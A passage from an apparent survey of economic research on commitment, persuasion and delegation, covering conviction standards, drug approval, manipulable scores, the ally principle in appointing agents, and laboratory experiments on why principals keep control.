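The strictest standards are risky if the judge doesn't know what evidence the prosecutor can get. Suppose the best available test incriminates every guilty defendant and 11 percent of the innocent ones, so a defendant who tests positive is guilty with probability 0.8. With a standard of 0.8, the judge is right 92.5 percent of the time. With a standard of 0.9, the prosecutor can never meet it, so she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* warns that punishing rules like this can cause large losses when the receiver doesn't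 know what information the sender can supply. It also shows that a receiver who simply acts on whatever the evidence suggests can lose the entire value of full information, as the judge did with a standard of 0.5.

The quota rules that the paper recommends avoid both problems, provided the sender cares at least a little about the right outcome. If the judge had to convict exactly 30 percent of defendants, the prosecutor couldn't affect the number of convictions, so he would have no reason to withhold his best test. The judge would be right 88 percent of the time with the imperfect test and always right with a perfect one. Few people would accept a conviction quota in a court. The paper's example is a chief executive who orders each division to dismiss 10 percent of its staff. A manager who likes a large division can no longer protect its size, so he designs the evaluation that best identifies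 whom to dismiss.

### When research costs money

Evidence was free for the prosecutor, but clinical trials are expensive. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research while an evaluator sees the results as they arrive. Her belief that the drug works rises or falls with the results. The company gives up if her belief falls so low that approval is too unlikely to justify the cost. The paper compares three arrangements that loosely match stages in the history of American drug regulation.

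- The company may apply only once, and the evaluator must then decide on the evidence so far. This resembles the early twentieth century, when companies chose when to go to market, and doctors and patients decided whether to use the drug.
- The evaluator can ask for more research. A law of 1938 required companies to submit safety data before marketing a drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to demand further evidence.
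- The evaluator fixes the standard before research starts, as the FDA arguably has done since the amendments of 1962.

Under the first arrangement, the company applies as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the evaluator to approve. It behaves like the prosecutor, and the evaluator gains nothing from the research. Under the second, she requires stronger evidence before approving.

If research were free and delay harmless, she would learn everything under both the second and third arrangements, so commitment would give her no benefit beyond that of being able to wait. Commitment can also be unnecessary when the agent holds verifiable evidence. Gao and Luo cite several papers that give conditions on payoffs and evidence under which the principal can carry out her best rule without committing to it in advance.

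When research costs money, the power to wait becomes a problem for the evaluator. Suppose a drug is good with probability 0.3, and she gains 1 from approving a good drug and loses 1 from approving a bad one. Nobody loses anything from delay itself, as before, but research is expensive enough that a company facing a standard of 0.9 expects to spend about 14 percent of what approval is worth to it.

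| Approval standard | Belief at which the company gives up | Probability of approval | Evaluator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.195 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.158 |
| 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.067 |

An evaluator who hasn't committed to a standard would always ask for more evidence, because she doesn't pay for it. The company expects this, so it does no research. Her best standard is about 0.9, and she has to promise not to raise it once the evidence meets it.

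In Henry and Ottaviani's model, delay is also harmful, so even an uncommitted evaluator stops asking for more evidence at some point. They show that she does better by committing to a standard somewhat below that point. She loses almost nothing from a small reduction, because the uncommitted standard was already her best response to the company's behaviour, and she gains more than she loses because the company now gives up less easily. The company benefits too, so both sides prefer that she commit. This evaluator commits to being more lenient than she will later want to be, whereas the judge commits to being stricter.

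A rule that changes with the evidence can do even better than a fixed standard. Henry and Ottaviani cite work by McClellan in which the evaluator starts with a fixed standard and lowers it gradually whenever the company is about to give up. Henry and Ottaviani also find that a regulator who counts the cost of research as a social loss may want to commit to a stricter standard, to discourage companies from testing unpromising drugs on patients.

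The standard that is best for the evaluator may not be best for her and the company together. Suppose approval is worth 0.5 to the company, in the same units as her gains. At her best standard their combined gain is 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 they get if the company may apply only once and she decides immediately. If research costs twice as much, her best standard falls to about 0.78 and the combined gain to 0.18, while the single-application arrangement yields 0.20. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the single-application arrangement always gives the larger combined gain once research is costly enough. An evaluator with more power to refuse makes the company abandon more good drugs, and she ignores what approval is worth to it.

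### Giving data less weight than it deserves

A principal who decides by a score faces a similar choice, except that she has to fix how much weight to give the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly a decision should respond to data that people can manipulate. In one application, a college sets scholarships by test scores. It wants each award to match the student's real preparation, but students differ in how well they can study to the test, and they do so more when the score matters more.

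Let w be the weight that the college puts on the score. In the simplest version, the score equals preparation plus w times the student's skill at gaming the test. The two traits vary equally and are unrelated, and squared error measures the loss. With the best constant added to every award, the expected loss is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to preparation, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. A college that ignores the score has a loss of 1. So does a naive college that gives scores their full weight of 1, based on data from before scores counted.

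When the naive college looks at the new scores, it finds that they are less reliable and that the best weight is now 0.5. Students then game the test less, which makes 0.8 look best, and after more adjustments the weight settles at about 0.68. The college then has no wish to change it, and its loss is 0.318. Fixing the weight at 0.59 lowers the loss to 0.289, but the college must keep that weight even though 0.74 will look better given the scores it receives.

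The reasoning is the same as for the lenient evaluator. At 0.68 the college uses the scores as well as it can, so a slightly lower weight does little harm, and it reduces gaming, which makes every score more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below any positive weight at which the adjustments could settle. When the two traits are unrelated, it is at least about 79 percent of that weight.

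The improvement in this example is only about 9 percent, but it can be far larger if the people who game the system most tend to deserve the least. Frankel and Kartik suggest, as an example, online sellers who pay for fake reviews and sell lower-quality products. In the most extreme cases, a platform that commits to a fixed weight on reviews does almost as well as if it knew the true quality, while one that keeps adjusting the weight does hardly better than if it ignored reviews.

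The advice to underweight a score can be wrong if the ability to game it is valuable. A student who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses, and a college that cares enough about this should give the score more weight than it would choose without a commitment. Competition also makes underweighting hard to sustain. A bank that deliberately underweighted credit scores would lose out to banks that didn't, so Frankel and Kartik treat underweighting in such markets as a policy for a government to impose.

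### Seeing less instead of promising

To keep their promises, the judge, the evaluator and the college all have to ignore something they know. A principal can avoid this problem by never receiving the information. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) examines when not receiving information works as well as promising to ignore it.

In his example, a firm's chief operations officer must decide whether to close a branch. The branch is viable with probability 2/3, and she gains 1 if she decides correctly. Only the branch manager knows whether it is viable, and he also decides whether to buy new equipment. He gains 1 if his equipment decision suits the branch's condition, and 2 if the branch stays open, viable or not.

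If she can see whether the manager invests, he always invests, because not investing would reveal that the branch was failing and she would close it. She therefore learns nothing from his choice, keeps the branch open, and is right two thirds of the time.

Now suppose she hears only from a middle manager, who says "fine" whenever the branch manager invests. When he doesn't, the middle manager says "bad" half the time and "fine" otherwise. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 by investing. If he doesn't invest, he gets 3 or 1 with equal odds, which also averages 2, so he is willing to make the right decision and not invest. She closes half of the failing branches and is right five sixths of the time. She could get the same result by watching him directly and promising to close only half of the branches that don't invest, but once she saw which branches hadn't invested, she would want to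 close them all. When she hears "fine" from the middle manager, she believes that the branch is viable with probability 4/5, so she wants to keep it open.

Whitmeyer proves that such a filter can always replace commitment when the principal has only two actions and values the agent's message only as information. Her default is the action she would take if she knew nothing. The best rule differs from the default only in the cases where it calls for the other action. If the rule is better than the default overall, the other action must be better on average in those cases, so she is willing to follow the rule.

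The judge can use the same idea. Suppose a clerk examines the evidence and tells her only whether it puts the probability of guilt at 0.9 or more. Her beliefs must average 0.3, the initial probability, so after a "no" the probability of guilt can't be above 0.3, however the prosecutor designed the investigation. She then acquits without having promised anything, so he has to meet the standard to get a conviction. She must not see the file herself, because evidence of 0.6 would again tempt her to convict. The method also works only if she would acquit without further evidence. If the initial probability of guilt were 0.6 and the prosecutor found out nothing, the judge would still convict after the clerk's "no".

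With three or more actions, a filter can fall short of commitment. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, the best rule has the principal sometimes choose a hedge after a message that only one type of agent sends. She would then learn exactly which type she faces from a recommendation to hedge, and would no longer want to hedge. Filters also fail when the agent's message itself matters to her. An employer who benefits from educated workers, but would hire an uneducated one too, may want to promise to hire only the educated, but no filter would make him turn the others down.

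The filter in the branch example leaves the manager of a failing branch indifferent about whether to invest. If he invests anyway, the officer is again right only two thirds of the time. She can prevent this by having the middle manager say "bad" slightly less often. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) studies a model in which the worst case is harder to avoid. A principal who commits fully may do very well if the agent responds as she hopes, but the agent always has another strategy that leaves her no better off than with no information. Committing only in part can give her a better guarantee.

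## Should the decision go to the agent with the closest preferences?

So far the principal has mostly had to work with one given agent. Political scientists use the name *ally principle* for two claims. One is that a principal who can choose among several agents does best to appoint the one whose preferences are closest to hers. The other is that she should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to hers. *Clerks or Kings?* (Palus and Yackee, 2016) describes a party-political version, in which elected officials give more discretion to agency officials of their own party.

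### Why closeness pays in the standard example

With the best cap, the principal's expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. It rises with the bias at the rate 2b(1 − 2b), which is positive for any b between 0 and 1/2, so the agent with the closest preferences is best. The second claim holds because the agent never wants less than b and may not take more than 1 − b, so the range of permitted actions he would use shrinks from both ends as his bias grows.

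| Bias | Actions the agent uses | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.0833 |

The first claim doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Anesi and Seidmann prove it for finitely many states, with an argument that works more widely. Suppose two agents would choose from the same list of actions, whatever it contains, and both want higher actions than the principal does, one by more than the other. In each state, the less biased agent picks either the same action as the other agent or a lower one. If he picks a lower one, it is at least as close to what he wants as the other agent's choice. The principal wants something lower still, so she prefers it too. She therefore does at least as well with the less biased agent in every state,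 whatever the probabilities of the states. Alonso, Gan and Hu have a version for a principal who knows only the agent's favourite actions.

How much a given bias matters depends on how uncertain the principal is. If the state is uniform over a range of width W, the loss under the best cap is b² − 4b³/(3W). At b = 0.3 and W = 1, her loss is 0.029 lower if she delegates than if she decides alone. If the range is twice as wide, it is 0.261 lower. Anesi and Seidmann call this the uncertainty principle, and they give an example where it fails, with three states that are not equally likely.

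### More bias without less discretion

The second claim fails more easily. Suppose the state is equally likely to be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For an agent with a bias of 0.35, the best list of options is 0.175, 0.525 and 0.842. For an agent with a bias of 0.4, it is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.867. The more biased agent gets the same number of options, but each one is higher.

The reason is that the listed actions must be far enough apart to stop the agent from choosing one that is too high for the state. In state 0, an agent with a bias of 0.35 wants 0.35, which is exactly halfway between 0.175 and 0.525, and he takes the lower action. With a bias of 0.4, he would take 0.525 from the same list. To prevent this, the principal raises that action, and she also raises the lowest action so that the next one needn't go too high. She drops the highest action only when the bias passes 0.5. A large enough increase in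 bias does narrow the range. At b = 0.6, for example, the list is 0.4 and 0.8.

She still prefers the closer agent throughout. Her expected loss is 0.031 when the agent's bias is 0.35 and 0.042 when it is 0.4. So Anesi and Seidmann find that the appointment version holds with few states, while the discretion version fails for most small changes in bias.

A legislature can prefer to have an ally running an agency and still give more discretion to an agency whose preferences are further from its own. This happens in Huber and McCarty's model of agencies that are bad at carrying out policy, as Jo (2010) explains in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*.

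### Loyalty against skill

The comparison so far assumes that every candidate knows the state. Let one agent have a bias of 0.2 and see the state exactly. Another has a bias of only 0.1, but his best estimate of the state has an error variance of 0.05. If each decides freely, the principal's expected loss is the squared bias plus the error variance:

- exact agent: 0.2² = 0.04
- closer agent: 0.1² + 0.05 = 0.06

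She should appoint the exact agent. An error variance of 0.05 is large, since someone who knew nothing would have 0.083. No list can supply information that the agent lacks, so even with an unbiased agent who had that error, her loss would be 0.05. With a cap, she does better than this by appointing an exact agent whose bias is up to about 0.28.

One might conclude that between two equally biased agents she should always take the more expert. That depends on what the less expert one doesn't know. Political scientists often model an amateur as someone who sees the state with some probability and otherwise knows no more than the principal does, and such an amateur is never better than an expert with the same bias. Anesi and Seidmann instead consider an amateur who can't tell certain states apart. Here are the actions under the best list for each, with the same four states and a bias of 0.4,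 when the amateur can't distinguish 0 from 1/3:

| State | Expert's action | Amateur's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 2/3 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Principal's expected loss | 0.042 | 0.032 |

In state 1/3 the expert wants 0.73. If the list held only 0.23 and 0.90, he would take 0.90, so the principal has to offer him 0.60 to keep him from doing that. The amateur knows only that the state is 0 or 1/3. On average he wants 0.57, which is halfway between the two actions on his list, and by assumption he then takes the lower one. He can't exploit the difference between the two states because he can't tell them apart.

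An expert with a bias of 0.36 would give the principal a loss of 0.033, so she is slightly better off with the amateur, even though the amateur is less informed and has preferences further from hers. Anesi and Seidmann conclude that finding political appointees to be less competent doesn't prove that politicians are giving up competence to get loyalty.

Sometimes the agent also gains from not knowing. Anesi and Seidmann's example is a defence attorney who must tell the court if her client intends to commit perjury. She and her client may both prefer that she not ask questions whose answers she would have to disclose.

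### Advisers who think the principal is wrong

The agent may also have to work to get his information. In the version of Szalay's model with a slightly biased agent, a small difference in preferences helped because it reduced the side effects of a gap in the list. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) find a different benefit when the principal keeps the decision and the agent only advises.

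A firm's head and her adviser both want output to match demand. She expects demand to be 0 and he expects 1, measured from last year's level, and hearing each other's views has not changed either one's mind. Each assigns a variance of 1 to their own forecast. A market study would estimate demand with an error variance of 1, so each would then give equal weight to the study and their original forecast.

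Without the study, he believes that she will produce 1 too little. With it, he expects the gap between them to shrink to 0.5. The study is worth 0.5 to him because it reduces uncertainty, and another 1² − 0.5² = 0.75 because he expects it to move her closer to his view. An adviser who shares her forecast but wants output to be 1 higher than demand expects the gap to stay at 1 whatever the study finds.

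The table assumes that everyone sees the result and that completing the study with probability p lowers the adviser's payoff by p². The losses in the last column are based on the head's own beliefs.

| Adviser | Value of the study to him | Probability that he completes it | Head's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her on everything | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Expects demand to be 1 higher | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
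| Wants output 1 above demand | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Expects demand to be 1 higher, wants output 0.5 below it | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The head does worse if the adviser can hide the result but not falsify it. The optimist in the second row will suppress some disappointing findings. She knows this, so if he reports nothing, she produces less than she otherwise would. He works even harder to avoid that outcome, but she loses the findings he hides. Che and Kartik prove that she is still better off with a sufficiently small difference of opinion than with none.

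They can't show the same for a small difference in preferences. In their numerical example, a small difference makes the principal worse off, and the difference helps her only once it is about twice the standard deviation of the state. The adviser in the last row avoids this problem because, once he has seen the study, his higher forecast and his taste for lower output cancel out. He then agrees with the principal about what to do, so he has no reason to hide what he learned.

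None of this helps if she lets the adviser decide. The optimist would then produce for the demand he expects, and the study would be worth only 0.5 to him because he would have no one to persuade. Che and Kartik show that a principal who delegates should pick a like-minded agent, but that she does better still by keeping the decision and consulting someone who disagrees a little. In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving the agent control could raise his effort. Both sides in that model agree to do nothing if neither finds anything out, so the agent doesn't need evidence to escape a default he dislikes.

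The argument requires that the head and the adviser still disagree after discussing their forecasts. If she suspected that his optimism reflected something he knew, she would revise her own forecast, and he would have less to gain from the study. Her prior beliefs can also matter when the two differ in their preferences. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares advisers biased against the decision she would make unaided with advisers biased towards it. If the adviser is fully informed and the distribution of states is symmetric, she does better with one biased towards that decision when the distribution has one peak, and with one biased against it when there are two. If only coarse information is available, an adviser biased against her unaided decision gathers more of it on average and is better for her.

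### When other people respond to the appointment

A principal may also want an agent whose preferences differ from hers because others will act on what they expect the agent to do. The best-known example is the conservative central banker in Kenneth Rogoff's "The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target" (1985), which Bendor, Glazer and Hammond cite in *Theories of Delegation in Political Science* (2000).

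In a simple version, a government wants zero inflation and employment one point above its normal level, and it minds squared misses of either target equally. Inflation raises employment only as far as it exceeds what people expected when they set wages. If people expected no inflation, the government would want to create half a point. People foresee this and expect more, until expectations settle at one point, where the government no longer wants to exceed what people expect. The result is one point of inflation and, on average, no extra employment.

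Shocks with a variance of 4 also hit employment after wages are set, and monetary policy can offset part of each one. The government may appoint a banker who cares less about employment than it does:

| Weight the banker gives employment, relative to inflation | Average inflation | Share of each shock offset | Government's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, like the government | 1 | one half | 4.00 |
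| 1/2 | 0.5 | one third | 3.47 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 5.00 |

The moderately conservative banker is better than the ally, while one who cares only about inflation is worse than either. Appointing any of them is a substitute for the government committing to a policy itself. If it could commit to zero average inflation and still offset half of each shock, its loss would be 3. The appointment works only if the government can't replace the banker as soon as it wants more inflation.

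The same thing happens in business. Anesi and Seidmann credit Vickers with the general point that a principal may appoint a more biased agent when other players will respond to his decision. For example, two firms with no costs might sell at a price of 1 minus their total output. If both managers maximize profit, each firm earns 0.111. If one owner instead appoints a manager who values each unit sold at 0.25 on top of profit, the rival sees this and cuts its output from 0.33 to 0.25, and the owner's profit rises to 0.125. But if both owners appoint managers who value sales, each choosing the bias that is best given the other's choice, each firm's profit falls to 0.08.

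The people who respond may also be the agent's own staff. Jo models an agency in which subordinates draft a policy and the head can change it with some effort. Suppose the legislature wants 0, the staff want 0.5, and the head will accept any draft within 0.3 of his own preference to avoid that effort. If the head also wants 0, the staff draft 0.3 and he accepts it. If he wants −0.3, they draft 0, which is what the legislature wants. A legislature that could choose any head would therefore not choose its closest ally. Intermediaries with an opposite bias helped in a similar way when passing on advice, but here the benefit comes from the head's power to change the draft.

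### What legislatures do

Researchers have tested the principle mainly on legislatures, which must decide how much of a policy to write into law and how much to leave to an agency. Because agencies' preferences are hard to measure, most studies compare unified government with divided government, in which different parties control the legislature and the executive. They assume that the agency's preferences are further from the legislature's when government is divided.

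Epstein and O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) covers important acts of Congress after the Second World War. According to a summary on adambrown.info, their discretion index is the amount of authority an act delegates minus an amount for constraints such as time limits, reporting requirements and legislative vetoes. They find that acts grant less discretion under divided government. In Jo's account, they also find that members of Congress are less likely to vote for delegation when the president belongs to the other party.

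The evidence from the American states is less clear:

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and Shipan (2002) | How detailed state laws on Medicaid were in 1995–96, with more detail taken to mean less discretion | The study reports more discretion under unified government; Jo finds the result unclear |
| Volden (2002) | Powers that states gave agencies over Aid to Families with Dependent Children, 1935–1996 | No link with divided government |

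Jo's objection to the first study is statistical. The estimated effect of a unified legislature depends on how well its members are paid, so calculating it means adding two coefficients. The study doesn't report how the errors in those coefficients are correlated, and without that readers can't tell how precise the sum is.

Even a clear result would test only half of the principle, because these data measure how much discretion a legislature grants, while the better-supported claim is about whom to appoint. Divided government is also a rough measure of bias, because the staff who do much of the work stay on when control of the government changes. And if a decision involves only a few possible states, a legislature that follows the theory perfectly may respond to an agency with somewhat more distant preferences by changing the agency's options without reducing them. Clinton and colleagues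 (2012) observe that empirical tests of delegation theories have lagged behind the theories themselves.

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, find that few results in the delegation literature depend on the usual assumption that the parties dislike risk. Surprisingly many depend on the assumption that the uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent chooses. That assumption fails when an agency knows how to run an existing programme but can only guess at the effects of a new one.

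### Using the principle

As a working rule, the ally principle is most reliable for choosing who will make a decision, when the candidates know about equally much and nobody else adjusts to the choice. Candidates seldom know equally much, so the principal usually has to weigh closeness against knowledge. If losses are squared, the agent will decide freely and his errors are unrelated to his bias, then bias and typical error count equally. An investor loses as much with an adviser whose bias is 0.1 and whose typical error is 0.2 as with one whose bias is 0.2 and whose typical error is 0.1.

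Differences in bias matter little among agents whose preferences are already close to the receiver's. With the best cap, going from no bias to a bias of 0.05 lowers her payoff by 0.0023, so an unbiased agent whose typical error is 0.05 is slightly worse for her than one who knows the state exactly but has that bias. If she can limit what the agent may do, she should give even more weight to skill, because a cap reduces the harm from bias but doesn't help when the agent has misjudged the state.

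## Do people delegate when it pays, and do they value deciding for its own sake?

The theory so far assumes that a principal delegates a decision whenever doing so raises her expected payoff. This is hard to check outside the laboratory, because an observer seldom knows what a manager would have gained by delegating. In an experiment, the researchers set the payoffs, so they know when delegating would earn a participant more. People often keep control even then, though some have good reasons.

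### Keeping control at a loss

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game for a principal and an agent. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one red card pays the principal 40 points, one blue card pays the agent 40, and the other 33 pay nothing.

The principal first either keeps the right to pick the card or transfers it irrevocably to the agent. Both then privately choose a search effort from 0 to 100, in steps of five, which is their percentage chance of finding out what every card pays. An effort of e costs 25(e/100)² points, so a 50 percent chance costs 6.25. The party without the right may recommend a card to the other, who picks one.

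Each player also gets points from the other's favourite card. The four versions of the game differ only in these amounts. In the table, "35/20" means the principal gets 35 points from the blue card and the agent gets 20 from the red one.

| Version | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average earnings if she kept control | Principal's average earnings if she delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
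| 20/35 | 0% | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20/20 | 0% | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35/35 | 100% | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35/20 | 100% | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

When the blue card is worth 35 points to the principal, she loses only 5 points if the agent picks it instead of the red one. Delegating also makes the agent search harder, because he can use what he finds. She should therefore delegate, but principals did so only about 40% of the time. Their choices were much closer to the prediction when keeping control was the better option.

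The experiments involved 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. In the main sessions, participants played ten rounds with changing partners and earned an average of 33.5 Swiss francs (about 35 dollars) for an hour's work.

The earnings in the table could overstate the benefit of delegating, since the principals chose for themselves whether to delegate. But Fehr and colleagues asked each principal how hard she expected the agent to search with and without delegation. They then calculated what a principal who kept control would have earned by delegating, if her expectations were right and she chose her own effort well. By this measure, 68 percent of the decisions to keep control lowered the principal's expected earnings in the 35/35 version, and 92 percent did in the 35/20 version. Even if she had stopped searching after delegating, the shares would have been 47 and 75 percent.

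In the 35/35 version, about a third of the decisions to keep control made sense given what the principal expected. Across all decisions, including those to delegate, principals chose the option they expected to earn them less roughly 44 percent of the time in that version and 53 percent in the other.

More practice increased delegation only a little. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger predicted gain from delegating, the delegation rate rose during the first half and then levelled off, averaging 56.5 percent over the last 25 rounds. By then most principals had settled into a habit, and 44 percent of them never changed their choice again.

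### What losing control does to effort

Authority affected effort more than the model predicts. In the 35/20 version, an agent's predicted search effort is 35 if the principal keeps control and 55 if the agent has it. On average, agents chose 17 and 65.

When the principal had control in that version, agents chose zero effort half the time. This is almost never sensible, because raising effort from zero to five cost only 0.06 points. Principals searched with an average effort of 58, so they would have needed the agent's recommendation about 42 percent of the time. An effort of five would therefore have earned the agent about 0.6 points, ten times its cost.

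The agents who gave up had apparently understood the game, since they searched at least as hard as the others when they had control themselves. Some other agents without control searched harder than was worthwhile, and across the four versions average effort was close to the best response to what they expected.

These reactions make delegation more valuable than the model predicts. In the 35/20 version, delegating should have raised the principal's earnings by 10 percent, but principals who delegated earned 45 percent more than those who didn't. Agents also earned less when the principal kept control, averaging 15.9 points instead of 18.1.

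### The sting of being overruled

Suppose a principal has delegated and then finds the red card. If the agent has also found his card, he takes the blue one, and she gets 35 points, the same as if she had found nothing. If she cares only about money, finding the red card in this case should have the same effect on what she does next as finding nothing.

The estimates by Fehr and colleagues imply that a principal whom the agent had just overruled was roughly 20 percentage points less likely to delegate in the next round than one who got the same payoff without knowing where the red card was. Participants in the 50-round sessions rated both situations on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 4.6 to being overruled and 6.0 to not knowing.

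In one 25-round version of the experiment, the party without control could neither search nor recommend a card, so a principal who delegated could not be overruled and never learned what she was missing. Principals delegated 67 percent of the time in this version, compared with 41 percent in a version where the agent could overrule them, even though delegating brought a larger gain in the latter. The two versions had only 14 and 16 principals, and they also differed in other ways. Principals still kept control about a third of the time when they could not be overruled, so a dislike of being overruled probably explains only part of their reluctance to delegate.

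Fehr and colleagues trace the reluctance to delegate to regret. Principals searched less hard after delegating than when they had control, so one who found the red card after delegating could be sure that she would also have found it, and taken it, had she kept control. A principal who expects this regret can avoid it by not delegating or, if she has already lost control, by not searching, which would explain why some principals did not search at all.

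As a check, some participants could accept or refuse bets with even odds of winning 6 francs or losing between 2 and 7. In the versions where delegation paid, each refused bet was associated with a 12 percent lower likelihood of delegating. But people who dislike losses also refuse such bets. Fehr and colleagues report that aversion to losses or risk explains little about how hard people searched, so regret is a likelier explanation of effort than either. The link between regret and the decision to delegate is less certain.

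### Sometimes keeping control is simply sensible

In the card game, both parties had to search. If the agent already knows the state, the principal can keep the decision and ask him, so the value of delegating depends on how much he would tell her.

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, compared two such games. In one, the principal does worse by delegating than by deciding herself, whether the agent is truthful or says nothing useful. Principals almost always kept control there, and agents told them the truth. In the other game, she should delegate. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, report that the results largely fitted the theory, but that many principals still kept control in the second game. Lai and Lim suggest that these principals expected agents to be less calculating than the theory assumes,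 and so to reveal something useful. If so, they kept control because of what they expected from agents, rightly or wrongly, rather than because they valued control for its own sake.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof let the principal limit what the agent may do, which brings their experiment closest to the delegation sets of the theory. She must choose project A, B or C, and only the agent knows which of four states holds. Here is what each project pays, in points:

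| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| 2 | 0 each | 100 each | 0 each |
| 3 | 0 each | 10 each | 100 each |
| 4 | 120 to her, 10 to him | 80 each | 10 to her, 120 to him |

The two agree about the best project in states 1 to 3, which are equally likely, and disagree in state 4. Let q be the probability that they agree. The table below shows the principal's expected earnings. The talk column is for the most informative equilibrium.

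| q | Allow all projects | Allow A and B | Allow only A | Keep control and listen | Principals who delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 29% |

At the two higher values of q, talk can be better for the principal than any list. In state 4, the agent would like to claim that it is state 3 so that she picks C. In equilibrium, she responds to that claim by picking A with probability 4/11 and C otherwise. He is then equally willing to claim that it is state 2, which gets him the compromise, B, for certain. She is willing to randomize because the claim of state 3 leaves her indifferent between A and C. An agent who makes the decision himself knows the state and has no reason to randomize. In the standard example, the principal never has two equally good actions to choose between,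 and full delegation is better for her than informative talk.

The 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam practised talk and delegation separately, for 20 rounds each, before the principals chose between the two. Sessions lasted about two hours, and participants earned 20 to 26 euros on average.

In the practice rounds, principals set limits much as they should in theory. They allowed 2.6 projects on average at q = 0.75, 1.9 at q = 0.6 and 1.7 at q = 0.4. When they could choose whether to delegate, they kept control in about two thirds of cases, with no significant trend as q changed. Keeping control seldom lowered their earnings. They had earned significantly more from talk than from delegation at q = 0.6, and the difference was not significant at the other two values.

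Principals who had done better under delegation in the practice rounds were more likely to choose it afterwards. Their answers to questions about control, power and authority didn't predict their choice. So a high rate of keeping control doesn't by itself show that people enjoy having it. The Zurich result is stronger evidence that they do, because those principals expected to lose money by keeping control.

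The principals in Amsterdam did make one error that lowered their earnings, but it was unrelated to control. At q = 0.4, the equilibrium strategy is to ignore the agent and always pick A. Instead, they often followed his messages and earned less than they would have with A. If even a few principals take messages at face value, an agent in state 2 gains by telling the truth, because those principals will pick B. Agents were almost always truthful in the first three states, but in the fourth they were open about the conflict in at most 12 percent of cases.

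Keeping control can have other practical uses. Brandts and Cooper (2025) study a manager with two agents who know the state but want opposite outcomes, and someone must also coordinate the agents' actions.

### Limits make people more willing to delegate

In the last ten rounds of some Amsterdam sessions, principals could no longer set limits and had to choose between talk and full delegation. Delegation fell from 35 to 15 percent at q = 0.6 and from 29 to 6 percent at q = 0.4. Part of the second drop is an artefact, since many of the earlier lists contained a single project and left the agent nothing to decide. But the comparison suggests research on all-or-nothing delegation, such as the Zurich card game, may understate how much discretion people would grant if they could rule out the worst choices.

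A well-known experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) suggested that agents might resent the limits. Principals could force agents to hand over a minimum amount, and when they did, some generous agents gave less than they would have given freely. One explanation is that people dislike limits on their autonomy, and another is that they respond to distrust with unkindness.

*Third-Party vs. Second-Party Control* (2015) tested whether agents resent the loss of autonomy or the person who imposes it, by letting an outsider with nothing to gain impose the control. Agents reacted less badly to the outsider's control, so their resentment seems to be directed at the person who imposes the limit. An organisation could therefore avoid some of it by having a neutral body set the limits.

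In the Amsterdam game, principals had little resentment to avoid. Agents who could choose only A or B in state 3 could punish the principal by picking A, which lowered both their payoffs by 10 points, but they did so in only 3 to 10 percent of cases. Agents also rewarded trust only modestly. When they had full discretion in state 4, they chose the compromise over their own favourite in 13 to 24 percent of cases.

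### Putting a price on the right to decide

A principal who refuses to delegate even when delegating would earn her more on average may value control, or she may dislike the particular risk that delegation involves. In 2014 Bartling, Fehr and Herz published a three-step method for separating these two motives. The steps are easiest to follow with invented numbers.

1. *Find the point of indifference.* Suppose the principal has a 50 percent chance of 100 points if she keeps the decision. If she delegates, she gets 80 points with a probability that depends on the agent. The experimenter asks how high this probability must be before she will delegate, and she says 75 percent.
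2. *Turn both options into lotteries.* One is a 50 percent chance of 100 points, and the other is a 75 percent chance of 80. Nobody mentions principals, agents or decisions any more.
3. *Ask what each lottery is worth to her.* She states the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place. Suppose she says 45 points for the first lottery and 53 for the second.

In the first step she was indifferent between keeping control and delegating, even though the lottery she would get by keeping control is worth 8 points less to her. So she values the right to decide at 8 points.

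In the third step, she values the same risks without the decision attached, which separates her liking for control from her attitude to risk. The difference in average payoffs, 10 points (60 minus 50), mixes the two. If she had asked for 75 percent only because she was cautious or disliked losses, she would have valued both lotteries equally.

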